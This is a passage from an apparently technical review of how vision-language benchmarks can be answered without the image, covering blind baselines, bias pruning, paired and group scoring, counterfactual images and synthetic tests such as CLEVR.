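The language model's gain doesn't show what the model learned, so Brown and colleagues also used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. A random forest is faster to train and easier to inspect, but someone has to hand-pick inputs such as the name of the object in the question and the average size of such objects in the training folds.

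The answer can easily leak into these inputs by accident. For a distance question, one tempting input is how often the object in the correct option has been the right answer before, but looking that up requires knowing which option is correct. Brown and colleagues checked for leaks by shuffling the answers in the test fold. They excluded any input that changed, because the change showed that it contained the answer.

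On questions about the size of objects, the forest scored 61.4%, while a guess based on overall answer frequencies scored 29.9%. Nearly all of its success came from one input, the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size well without seeing it. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so the average is little help. These results don't show whether knowing the typical size of a dishwasher should count as a shortcut.

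The scoring rule makes such guesses pay. *ReTAC* (2026), which tested a system on part of VSI-Bench, describes the rule for numerical answers, called mean relative accuracy. It checks the answer against ten tolerances, from 5% to 50%, and awards a tenth of a mark for each one that the answer meets. For a guess $\hat{y}$ and a correct answer $y$,

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{t \in \{0.05,\, 0.10,\, \ldots,\, 0.50\}} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y} \le t\right]$$

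A guess of 90 cm for a dishwasher that measures 94 cm is off by 4.3% and gets full marks.

Counting questions had an even simpler pattern. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, reports that "2" was the answer to 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions, and that always answering "2" scored 62%. The extra nine points presumably come from partial credit. If the right answer is 3, a guess of 2 is off by a third, which meets four of the ten tolerances and earns 0.4. The answer was so often "2" because VSI-Bench left out objects that appear only once, to avoid trivial questions, and rooms seldom contain many objects of the same kind. *ReVSI* brought back some questions with the answer 1 and added others that ask for the total number of two kinds of object.

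*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) exploited these averages without any training. It calculated the average size of each kind of object and of the rooms from VSI-Bench's own answers, and put them in the prompt. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which still had the video, improved from 47% to 64% on object sizes and from 14% to 61% on distances between objects. VLM-3R, which was trained specifically on spatial questions, scored 49% on the distances.

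The jump on distances is odd, because knowing the average length of a sofa doesn't tell you how far the sofa is from the door. Perhaps the model mainly learned from the numbers what units and scale to use. If so, part of the improvement came from fixing badly expressed answers, not from a shortcut. The rise on object sizes is easier to interpret.

### Higher scores with little help from the video

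Nobody has to train on the test itself to benefit from its patterns. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms from the same three collections of 3D scans. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, on these questions and then ran it on VSI-Bench with and without the video:

| | Without video | With video | Advantage from the video |
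|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9% | 36.7% | 10.8 points |
| After training | 44.7% | 57.1% | 12.4 points |

Training raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and by 18.8 points without it. The model could therefore get almost all of the improvement without seeing the video. It may still have learned something about space, since it may have used the video to answer some questions that it could also have guessed. But the experiment gives little evidence that the model became much better at judging space, which someone who saw only the scores with the video would probably conclude.

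Developers do train on data of this kind. *Cambrian-P* (2026) trained a video model on VSI-590K, a dataset that resembles VSI-Bench. It acknowledges that this training naturally fits the model's answers to VSI-Bench, and gives this as one reason why the model improved less on *ReVSI* than on VSI-Bench. *ReVSI* uses the same videos with new annotations. *Beyond 3D VQAs* compared several specialised models with the general models they were built from. One, SpaceR-7B, gained 14.2% on VSI-Bench, but the specialised models lost as much as 7.7% on other spatial benchmarks.

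### Removing the most predictable questions

Brown and colleagues use the bias scores in a procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning. They remove a batch of the questions with the highest scores, retrain the text-only model on the rest, recalculate the scores and repeat. The retraining matters because each removal changes the answer statistics. If the first batch includes most of the counting questions with the answer 2, for example, 3 may become the best guess.

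Removing predictable questions is bound to lower a blind score, so that alone proves little. A better measure is whether the video becomes more useful. The researchers compared several ways of pruning VSI-Bench, using the LLaVA-Video-7B model they had trained:

| Questions removed | Share removed | Advantage from the video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 points |
| At random | 54% | 12.4 points on average |
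| Highest bias scores, with multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 points |
| Highest bias scores within each type of question | 54% | 14.1–14.7 points |
| By rules that the researchers wrote for each type | 54% | 16.7 points |

The automatic method beat random removal only when it removed more than half of the benchmark, and the handwritten rules did better. On MMMU, where the text-only model had learned nothing, removing the 100 highest-ranked questions had about the same effect as removing 100 at random.

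The researchers released the version made with handwritten rules as VSI-Bench-Debiased, which keeps 2,362 of the original 5,130 questions. Without the video, the trained model scores 32.0% on this version, down from 44.7% on the full benchmark. With the video, it scores 48.7%, down from 57.1%. Much of the pattern remains, since the trained model still scores 11.8 points higher than the untrained one without the video and 16.8 points higher with it. So about 70% of the improvement from training still needs no video, compared with over 90% on the full benchmark.

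The pruning also changed what the test covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their diagnosis on the finished set, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns.

The size of a model's drop on the debiased version is hard to interpret without a blind run on both versions, because the debiased questions seem to be harder for all models. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) treats good debiased scores as proof of real spatial ability for two models that fell by 6.3 points each, from 62.7% to 56.4% and from 63.3% to 57.0%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B also fell by 6.3 points, though it had one of the lowest blind scores in Brown and colleagues' comparison.

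The choice of text-only model also affects which questions are selected for removal. When researchers used the language model and the random forest to select 200 questions each from VSI-Bench, only about 19 questions were in both sets. Some of the difference may come from the ranking method, because the researchers ranked questions by the gain from training for the language model and by the bias score itself for the forest. But even replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the thousand highest-ranked questions. The method is better at showing that a benchmark has a problem than at identifying which questions to delete.

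### Questions with no answer

The same kind of diagnosis works on tests of whether a model knows when to decline. These benchmarks mix ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, and the model has to tell them apart. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) examined three such benchmarks. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the text or the image of each item, saved its internal activations and trained a small classifier on them to predict whether the question was answerable. Like Brown and colleagues, they used five-fold cross-validation.

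| Benchmark | Text only | Image only | Highest result on any subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% | 99.8% (text) |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 60.9% | 99.7% (image) |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% | 61.5% (text) |

On MM-UPD, a text-only model could nearly always predict the label. The text included the answer options, so the clue may be in those rather than in the questions.

TUBench has a more visible flaw. It makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out some of the cells, and the classifier could identify those items without seeing the question. A model should decline to answer when the question asks about a blank cell, but if every table with a blank cell comes with an unanswerable question, the model can decline without reading the question. Adding questions about filled cells in the same tables would remove this shortcut.

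UNK-VQA does much better, with results close to chance. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) describes how UNK-VQA's makers altered existing VQA items in five ways: replacing a word, negating the question, swapping the image, masking part of the image, or copying and moving part of it. Spreading the changes across both text and image may be why neither reveals much alone.

He and Chen then built their own benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. They started with 30,386 questions, trained a text-only classifier and kept 8,357 whose labels were hard for it to predict. Of these, 4,066 were labelled unanswerable. Another model checked those 4,066 against the photographs, and only 926 passed. A filter like this tends to keep mislabelled questions, because a wrong label is hard to predict from the text, so the check was essential.

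On the finished benchmark, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the text-only classifier scored 48.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A different model might still find clues in the text, because this classifier used the same underlying model as the filter, which had removed exactly the questions that such a classifier could predict.

### When each half looks clean

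Even a perfect text-only model would miss any shortcut that appears only when a model has both the text and the image. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a model's failure on part of the input rules out only patterns in that part.

Four items are enough to show this. Suppose a small test uses two photographs of a door, one taken by day and the other at night:

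| Photograph | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Day, door open | Is the door open? | Yes |
| Day, door open | Is the door closed? | No |
| Night, door closed | Is the door open? | No |
| Night, door closed | Is the door closed? | Yes |

A text-only model can't beat 50%, because each question comes with two images, and the answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. An image-only model can't either, because each image also has one question answered "yes" and one answered "no". The balanced VQA dataset likewise pairs each question with two images that give different answers, in an attempt to force models to look at the image.

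But a model can score 100% without finding the door, just by measuring how bright the photograph is. If the photograph is bright, the model answers "yes" to "open" and "no" to "closed", and if it is dark, the model gives the opposite answers.

Feng and colleagues made the same point with SNLI, a text-only dataset in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that only the two words together identified the answer. A model could then score perfectly if it saw both sentences but no better than chance if it saw only one.

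They also found a natural example in SNLI, where a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.1% of the time. Researchers often call the remaining questions "hard" and assume that they require real understanding. Adding one word, the last noun of the first sentence, raised accuracy to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the hard questions. For example, given the second sentence "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera", the model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

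A similar check for VQA would give a text-only model one crude fact about the image, such as its brightness. This would catch the door shortcut only if somebody had thought to test brightness. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible shortcut, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a pattern that involves the missing image. A photograph of an open door at night would expose the brightness rule even if nobody suspected it.

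## Changing the image while keeping the question

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses an image is to change the image. In the *paired design*, the model is given the same question about two images that have different correct answers, such as "Is the hydrant red?" for a red hydrant and then for a white and orange one. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once.

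Researchers can score the two answers separately or give a mark only when both are right. Marking by pair is the smallest case of a *group score*, which gives a mark only when a model answers every item in a linked set correctly. For yes-or-no questions, the choice makes a large difference:

| Model | Score by item | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image and repeats its answer | 50% | 0% |
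| Guesses "yes" or "no" at random each time | 50% | 25% |
| Sees the answer in half of the pairs and repeats itself on the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Sees the answer in half of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest | 75% | 62.5% |

If a model uses the images to answer correctly in a share $p$ of the pairs and gives the same answer for both images in the rest, its score is $p + (1-p)/2$ by item and $p$ by pair. The pair score needs no correction for guessing as long as the guesses depend only on the question. If the model guesses at random between the two answers for each image, its pair score is $p + (1-p)/4$.

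### The balanced version of VQA

Goyal and colleagues used pairs of photographs to build the balanced version of VQA. They showed a worker a question about a photograph, its answer and 24 similar photographs. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph.

For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the object the question asked about was too small for the similar photographs to include it, and sometimes the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the old one.

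The researchers then tested existing models on the new questions:

| Model | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the balanced version | Trained and tested on the balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Hierarchical co-attention | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| Winner of the 2016 contest | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

Every model, including the one that never saw an image, lost six or seven points when only the test changed. The contest winner's lead over the question-only model was about the same on both tests (12.2 and 12.8 points), but it grew to 16.1 points after training on the balanced data. Part of that growth came from having about twice as much training data, as the lead was 14.6 points with equal amounts. So the balanced test removed points that models had earned from language priors, and training on the balanced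 data seems to have made them use the images more.

The contest winner's accuracy fell most on yes-or-no questions, from 81.2% to 70.4%. In the 2016 contest, the top four entries had scored within 0.15 points of each other on these questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that very different models had scored alike because they all relied on the same priors.

They also scored the hierarchical co-attention model by pair. After training on the original data, it answered both items correctly in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both images in 59.9%. A model that gets half of the items right would get both right in about 25% of pairs if its successes fell at random. Training on the balanced data raised correct pairs to 17.7% and lowered pairs with the same answer to 49.4%.

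The official VQA score was still calculated per item, not per pair, so a model without images could do fairly well. On the official test of the balanced version, a question-only model scored 44.3% and the contest winner's method scored 62.3%. On yes-or-no questions, the question-only model scored 67.0%, and always answering "yes" scored 61.2%. Both would have scored 50% if every question had come with two images, one for each answer. The higher scores presumably come from questions without a partner, pairs whose answers turned out to be the same, and the lenient VQA scoring rule.

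### Two images and two texts

Later tests paired the texts as well as the images. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets of two images and two captions. The two captions in each set use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", so a model that only checks which objects are present can't tell them apart. Four experts wrote the captions and found the images by hand.

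In Winoground, a model rates how well each caption matches each image rather than answering questions. Each set has four ratings. The *text score* counts the sets in which the model prefers the right caption for both images, and the *image score* counts those in which it prefers the right image for both captions. The *group score* counts the sets that meet both conditions. *Why is Winoground Hard? (2022)* swaps the names of the text and image scores.

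Random ratings give a text score of 25% and an image score of 25%, because each depends on two separate comparisons. For the group score, both correct combinations must be rated above both incorrect ones. There are six equally likely choices for which two of the four ratings come out on top, and only one is right, so the chance level is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{4}{2}} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 16.7\%$$

People reached a group score of 85.5%, although they saw one image and one caption at a time and judged only whether the two matched. The best model, VinVL, scored 14.5%, which is below chance. A model can score below chance because one that always prefers the same caption, whatever the image, scores zero. When both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background, most models had a group score of 0%.

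Models of this kind still scored poorly three years later. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) lists a group score of 10.75% for SigLIP 2 and 13.25% for its largest version, or 14.75% with the paper's proposed improvement. But SigLIP 2 only rates how well an image and a text match, so its score is weak evidence about today's vision-language models, which write answers.

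*NaturalBench* (2024) applied a similar design to question answering. Its makers built the items as follows:

1. Take photographs with captions and find two whose captions an image-matching model such as CLIP mixes up.
2. Give both captions to ChatGPT and ask for questions that have different answers for the two photographs.
3. Have two people answer each question about each photograph, with "unanswerable" as an option. Keep the item only if both choose the intended answer.

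Each finished set has two photographs and two questions, which makes four items. The correct answer changes, for example from "yes" to "no", if either the photograph or the question is swapped for the other one in the set. The English part has 7,600 items, of which 5,800 are yes-or-no questions and the rest have two options. Random guessing gets all four items in a set right $(1/2)^4$ of the time, or 6.25%. This is lower than Winoground's chance level because a model can answer "yes" to any number of the four items, while Winoground only compares a model's ratings with each other.

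The last column below is the item score raised to the fourth power, which is the group score to expect if right answers fell independently:

| | By item | Both images of a question | All four items | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
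| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |

GPT-4o was the best model when the benchmark came out, and the results for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025. The o3 model trailed people by 37 points when scored by group but by only 11 when scored by item. Most of the larger gap comes from scoring by group, since o3's group score is almost exactly the score expected from its item score.

The group score is more informative for the weaker models, which fall below the prediction. LLaVA-1.5 tended to repeat its answer across the two images, so its right answers rarely came in complete sets. A model that matches the prediction may still repeat itself sometimes, because having its errors concentrated in a few hard sets raises its group score and can hide some repetition.

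The design was effective against blind guessing. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the images, and its group score on the other half stayed at chance. On six older benchmarks, the same training raised its score well above chance, sometimes to the level of a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained with the images.

They also tested whether the models' probabilities contained information that their answers didn't show. For each set of four items, they adjusted the probability threshold between the two possible answers so that the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Its probabilities had often ranked the items correctly even when it answered "yes" to all four. But the adjustment relies on the answers being evenly split, and that information isn't available to a model answering one question at a time. It also raises the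 chance level from 6.25% to 16.7%, by the same reasoning as for Winoground.

NaturalBench may also be harder for some models than for others. The paper says that the benchmark targets no particular model, but its photographs were chosen because CLIP confuses them, and LLaVA-1.5 and many of the other open models in the comparison encode images with a version of CLIP. These models' scores are probably lower than they would be on pairs chosen another way.

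### Familiar objects with a changed count

Goyal and colleagues could not find a second photograph that would change the answer to questions about the color of bananas, because nearly all bananas are yellow. A language prior helps most on questions like these. Image editors and drawing programs can now make the missing pictures.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses images of familiar things with the number of parts changed. Birds have a third leg, mammals have a fifth, and the Adidas logo has a fourth stripe. Flags have the wrong number of stars or stripes, chessboards are missing pieces, and game boards have extra rows. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Two further tasks use optical illusions and patterned grids.

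Five models from the first half of 2025 correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. On the altered images, they averaged 17.05%, and the best, o4-mini, scored 20.25%. Accuracy was 1.01% on altered images of birds and 2.50% on those of mammals.

The drop alone doesn't show why the models failed. They may have recalled the usual number, or they may simply be bad at counting. Vo and colleagues used several controls to separate the two:

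- They wrote down the familiar wrong answer in advance and counted how often models gave it. It made up 75.7% of all answers, or roughly nine in ten of the errors.
- They masked out the background, and accuracy rose by 21 points.
- They wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the image, and accuracy fell by two to six points.
- They showed each image at three sizes, which made little difference.

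The first control is strong, but it slightly favors the recall explanation. The researchers usually changed the count by one, so a model that miscounts by one will give the familiar number about half the time. Nine in ten is still much more than half, although the illusion questions raise the figure because they allow only one wrong answer. Masking the background may remove a cue to the familiar answer, but it also makes the object easier to find, so its effect fits both explanations.

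In the patterned grids, the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The researchers invented these grids, so models could not have learned them from the internet, yet models often gave the number that would fit the pattern in the neighbouring cells. A misleading expectation can therefore come from the rest of the image as well as from memory.

### Inverted illusions

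Optical illusions allow a tighter control. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size to people because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models often answer correctly that the circles are equal, but the illusion is famous, so they could have learned the answer from text.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a test built from 27 classic illusions, each shown in several versions. In one illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles surrounding them. The inverted version makes the two circles differ in size by one of ten amounts, so the right answer changes. The controls remove the surrounding circles. A model gets a mark only if it correctly answers both the question ("Are they the same?") and its reversal ("Are they different?"). Random guessing scores 25%, and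 always saying "yes" scores zero.

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, inverted | Control, original | Control, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5's 4.5% accuracy is far below chance, so the model was consistently giving the textbook answer to pictures for which that answer was no longer correct. It was correct on about half of the changed controls, where the difference was just as large, so a failure to detect the difference can't be the whole explanation. It could be for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which missed most of the changes even without the illusion.

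Sun and colleagues summarise the comparison in a ratio, the drop on illusions divided by the drop on controls. For GPT-5 it is

$$R = \frac{91.7 - 4.5}{96.6 - 52.2} \approx 1.97$$

A ratio above 1 means the illusion makes the change harder to notice. Low ratios are difficult to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a ratio of 0.23 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 0.13, but the researchers attribute Haiku's low ratio to reliance on visual input and Qwen's to poor visual perception.

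The credit to Haiku may be too generous. If a model can't see the difference and says "same" for a fixed share of the images, its scores on the originals and the inverted images add up to 100%. It scores 50% on both if that share is 50%, and 95% and 5% if the share is 95%. GPT-5's two scores add up to 96%, and so do Haiku's. Haiku's results could therefore come from a model that looks carefully but misses the smaller changes, but they fit equally well with one that says "same" about half the time whatever it is shown. Scoring each original and its inverted version as a pair would distinguish these two explanations.

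The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the two targets carefully. On the size illusions, this raised GPT-5's score on inverted images from 2.0% to 66.0%, but lowered its score on the originals from 98.4% to 14.1%. The instruction seems mainly to have changed GPT-5's default answer from "same" to "different", because a model that was comparing the circles should do well on both versions. Sun and colleagues instead conclude that GPT-5 can see the difference once it stops relying on memory.

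The controls are better evidence that GPT-5 can see. With the same instruction, it scored 100% on the original size controls and 65.4% on the changed ones. Oddly, though, its accuracy on the changed controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the changes became stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to see.

### Marking in groups

Any set of related questions can have a group score, even if the image stays the same. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 800 videos with four questions each and eight options per question. It uses two marking rules, neither of which is all-or-nothing:

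- Some groups test one skill in several ways. A model that gets $N$ of the four questions right earns $(N/4)^2$, so two right answers earn a quarter of the marks instead of half.
- Other groups follow the steps of an argument, such as working out that a character has faked their own death. Only the unbroken run of right answers from the first question counts, so a correct conclusion earns nothing after an early mistake.

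People scored 94.9% by item and 90.7% by group. Gemini-3-Pro, the best model at publication, scored 66.1% by item and 49.4% by group. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* reports a later run in which Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 68.2% and 51.5%.

*Video-MME-v2* treats the fall from 66.1 to 49.4 as a sign that the model is inconsistent across related questions. But squaring lowers the score of any model that makes mistakes. If a model gets each question right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its expected score under the squared rule is

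$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{4}$$

This formula comes very close to the published scores for the groups that use the squared rule:

| | By item, all questions | Expected squared score | Actual squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The match is approximate because the item scores also cover the step-by-step groups. Still, these group scores add little information to the item scores. Neither does the benchmark's "robustness ratio", the group score divided by the item score, which is about 75% for Gemini-3-Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. Under the formula, the ratio is $(1 + 3p)/4$, so it rises with accuracy even if no model is more consistent than another. A fairer measure of consistency would be the difference between a model's actual group score and the group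 score predicted from its item score.

This also helps to explain why the exact scoring rule seems to matter little for rankings. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of paired ordinary and infrared aerial video, scored the same groups by the share of right answers, by the square of that share, and by all-or-nothing marking. The models ranked in broadly the same order each time.

Group marking makes guessing less effective. Without the video, Gemini 3.6 Flash still scored 26.7% by item on Video-MME v2, where chance is 12.8%, and 10.2 by group, where chance is 3.5. After correcting for chance, removing the video left the model with 25% of its item score but only 14% of its group score.

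The price is that group marking also magnifies small errors. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, its slips fall at random, and the groups have four questions. Under an all-or-nothing rule it scores

$$0.95^4 \approx 81.5\%$$

which is the same penalty as for four rotations of the answer options. Wrong reference answers have the same effect as slips. If 5% of those are wrong too, and the model's slips never happen to match them, its answers will agree with the reference 90.3% of the time:

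| Marking rule | 5% slips | 5% slips and 5% wrong reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| By item | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Squared, groups of four | 91.4% | 83.7% |
| All-or-nothing, groups of four | 81.5% | 66.3% |

A reader who saw only the 66.3% might think the model fails on a third of the material. Errors of this size are realistic, since the relabelling of LVBench described earlier moved the correct answer to another existing option in about 6% of questions. LVBench doesn't use group marking, but if it marked its questions in random groups of four, 22% of the groups would contain at least one such error.

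Magnifying small differences between models can be useful near saturation. Models that score 95% and 99% by item look almost the same, but they score 81.5% and 96.1% under all-or-nothing marking. This helps only if the reference answers are accurate enough for the original four-point difference to be real.

### What a correct pair leaves open

If a model answers both halves of a pair correctly far more often than chance, its answers must depend on the images, but they may depend on the wrong features. In the earlier example of the door photographed by day and by night, a model could answer every paired question correctly from the brightness alone. Goyal and colleagues chose similar images, which leaves fewer such differences to exploit, but two separate photographs always differ in some ways unrelated to the question.

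Altering a single image avoids most of those differences, but the alteration can leave traces. Vo and colleagues used image generators to make and edit their images of animals and logos, and an added leg might have an unusual texture or a blurred edge. If every edited image has an unusual answer, a model could learn to recognise the editing and add one to the usual count.

Traces of this kind can't explain the low scores in 2025, since they would have made the test easier. The models also did badly on flags and boards that the researchers had drawn with code. But traces could inflate the scores of later models, especially those trained on similar pictures. A high score might then mean either that a model counts legs or that it recognises edited images. To find out which, researchers could have the editor redraw one of a dog's four legs without adding a fifth, since a model that counts would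 still answer "4".

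## Controlling the answer statistics by construction

Pairing images balances the answers to one question at a time. Some researchers instead control the balance of answers across a whole test by choosing or generating each question with its answer in mind. If they succeed, knowing how often each answer occurs doesn't help a guesser.

### A coin flip at every step

*Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) described such a test in the year the VQA dataset came out. A program asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a photograph of a city street. It first looks for an object, such as a person in a particular part of the picture, and checks that only one fits the description. Then it asks about that object's properties and its relations to objects found earlier. Brown University (2015), where some of the researchers worked, gives the example "Are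 person1 and person2 talking?" After each reply, the system under test receives the correct answer and the next question.

The program picks the next question as follows:

1. List the questions that make sense at this point. A question about a person's hat, for example, can only come after the test has singled out a person.
2. For each one, find the annotated training examples that match the correct answers so far, and calculate the share $p$ for which the answer would be "yes".
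3. Keep the questions for which $|p - \frac{1}{2}|$ is close to zero.
4. Choose one of these at random, preferring simple questions and ones that continue with the same object.

"Is there a vehicle?" drops out at step 3 if nearly every street in the training images has one.

The best strategy for a model that ignores the photograph is to give the more likely answer each time. If $p$ always lies between 40% and 60%, even a model given every value of $p$ would be right at most 60% of the time with this strategy, and its chance of getting 20 questions in a row right would be at most $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000.

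This protection depends on good estimates of $p$. If each answer rules out half of the training images, only about one in a thousand still matches after ten questions. The researchers required at least 80 matching images, so they had the program ignore earlier answers that they considered irrelevant. For instance, the program ignores what a person is wearing when it estimates how likely it is that there is a car elsewhere in the picture. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a guesser with better statistics could exploit it.

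The test also needs a human operator, who either gives the correct answer to each question or rejects the question as ambiguous. Brown University's example is asking whether someone is carrying something when most of their body is hidden. Nobody could annotate every possible question in advance, so the operator answers them as they come up, which Geman and colleagues call "just-in-time truthing". Scoring a "yes" or "no" answer is then trivial, but a person has to spend time on every new photograph.

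The idea of a visual Turing test had some influence. Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019) wrote in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* that many researchers in the field saw their tasks mainly as steps towards such a test.

### Computing the answer from the scene

No operator is needed if a computer draws the picture, because the computer already has a complete record of what is in it. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) used this method to generate 100,000 images and almost a million questions. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

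Each CLEVR image shows three to ten objects on a plain surface. Each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. The questions come from 90 *question families*. Each family has a template for a small program and, on average, four ways of phrasing that program in English.

One example in the paper is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The scene has a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in front of it and a small brown cube at the front. The program runs from the inside out:

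| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Take all objects in the scene | Large cube, cylinder, small cube |
| Keep the cylinders | Cylinder |
| Check that there is exactly one | Cylinder |
| Find everything behind it | Large cube |
| Keep the cubes | Large cube |
| Check that there is exactly one | Large cube |
| Read off its colour | Brown |

If the scene had two cylinders, the first check would fail and the generator would discard the question. It also discards questions with an unnecessary step, as this one would have if the scene had only one cube.

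The generator then evens out the answers within each family by throwing away some questions whose answers are too common, a method called *rejection sampling*. For example, if 70% of a family's answers were "yes", the generator could keep every "no" question and three sevenths of the "yes" questions.

This worked very well for questions about an object's colour. A network trained on the questions alone scored about 12.5% on them, which is the chance level for eight colours. It worked less well for other questions, such as those asking whether there are fewer of one thing than another. A question-only network scored 73% on these in a later test in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017), although "yes" and "no" were about equally common. Longer descriptions tend to fit fewer objects, and there are usually fewer "large red metal cubes"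 than "cubes", so the network could presumably compare the lengths of the two descriptions. Balancing the answers within a question family therefore doesn't rule out patterns that depend on the wording.

A question can also need fewer steps than its program contains. In the worked example, both cubes are brown, so a model that ignores "behind the cylinder" still gets the right answer. Because Johnson and colleagues had the programs, they could find such cases automatically by deleting steps and checking whether the answer changed. Accuracy fell as the number of necessary steps rose, though it had seemed unrelated to the total length of the program. This analysis would be hard to do with questions that people wrote about photographs.

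### How quickly models solved CLEVR

People scored 92.6% on CLEVR, going by the majority answer of three workers on 5,500 questions. The table shows how quickly models overtook them:

| Who answered | Date of paper | All questions | Comparing two objects' attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | December 2016 | 92.6% | 96.0% |
| Question-only network | December 2016 | 46.8% | 51.8% |
| Best model at publication | December 2016 | 68.5% | 52.3% |
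| Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues | May 2017 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Santoro and colleagues | June 2017 | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Yi and colleagues | October 2018 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The models specialised in different ways. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues used one network to translate the question into a program and another to run that program on the image. In *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) built a network that applies the same calculation to every pair of image regions, which suits questions that compare objects.

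In the original CLEVR paper, all of the models scored about 50% on comparing attributes. The paper suggested that the best model's attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once, but the low scores were not enough evidence for this. Santoro and colleagues retrained the same design with better settings and raised its score on these questions from 52.3% to 75.4%. Even with clean questions and exact answers, a low score may only show that the model was poorly tuned.

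*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) went furthest in fitting the model to the test. Its system turns the image into a table of objects and the question into a program, then runs the program on the table. The system needed only 270 example programs, three from each question family, along with ordinary questions and answers. It scored 74.4% with one example program per family and 89.5% with two.

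This is almost CLEVR's generator run backwards. The system does find the objects and carry out the steps, so it isn't using a trick like borrowing a caption. But its skill covers only a tiny world of three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. These make 96 kinds of object, so it takes $\log_2 96 \approx 6.6$ bits to describe one apart from its position. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) gives the figure as under 7 bits and expresses doubt that CLEVR results carry over to the real world. Johnson and colleagues had themselves warned that a system built around the CLEVR world might do well on the benchmark but generalise badly.

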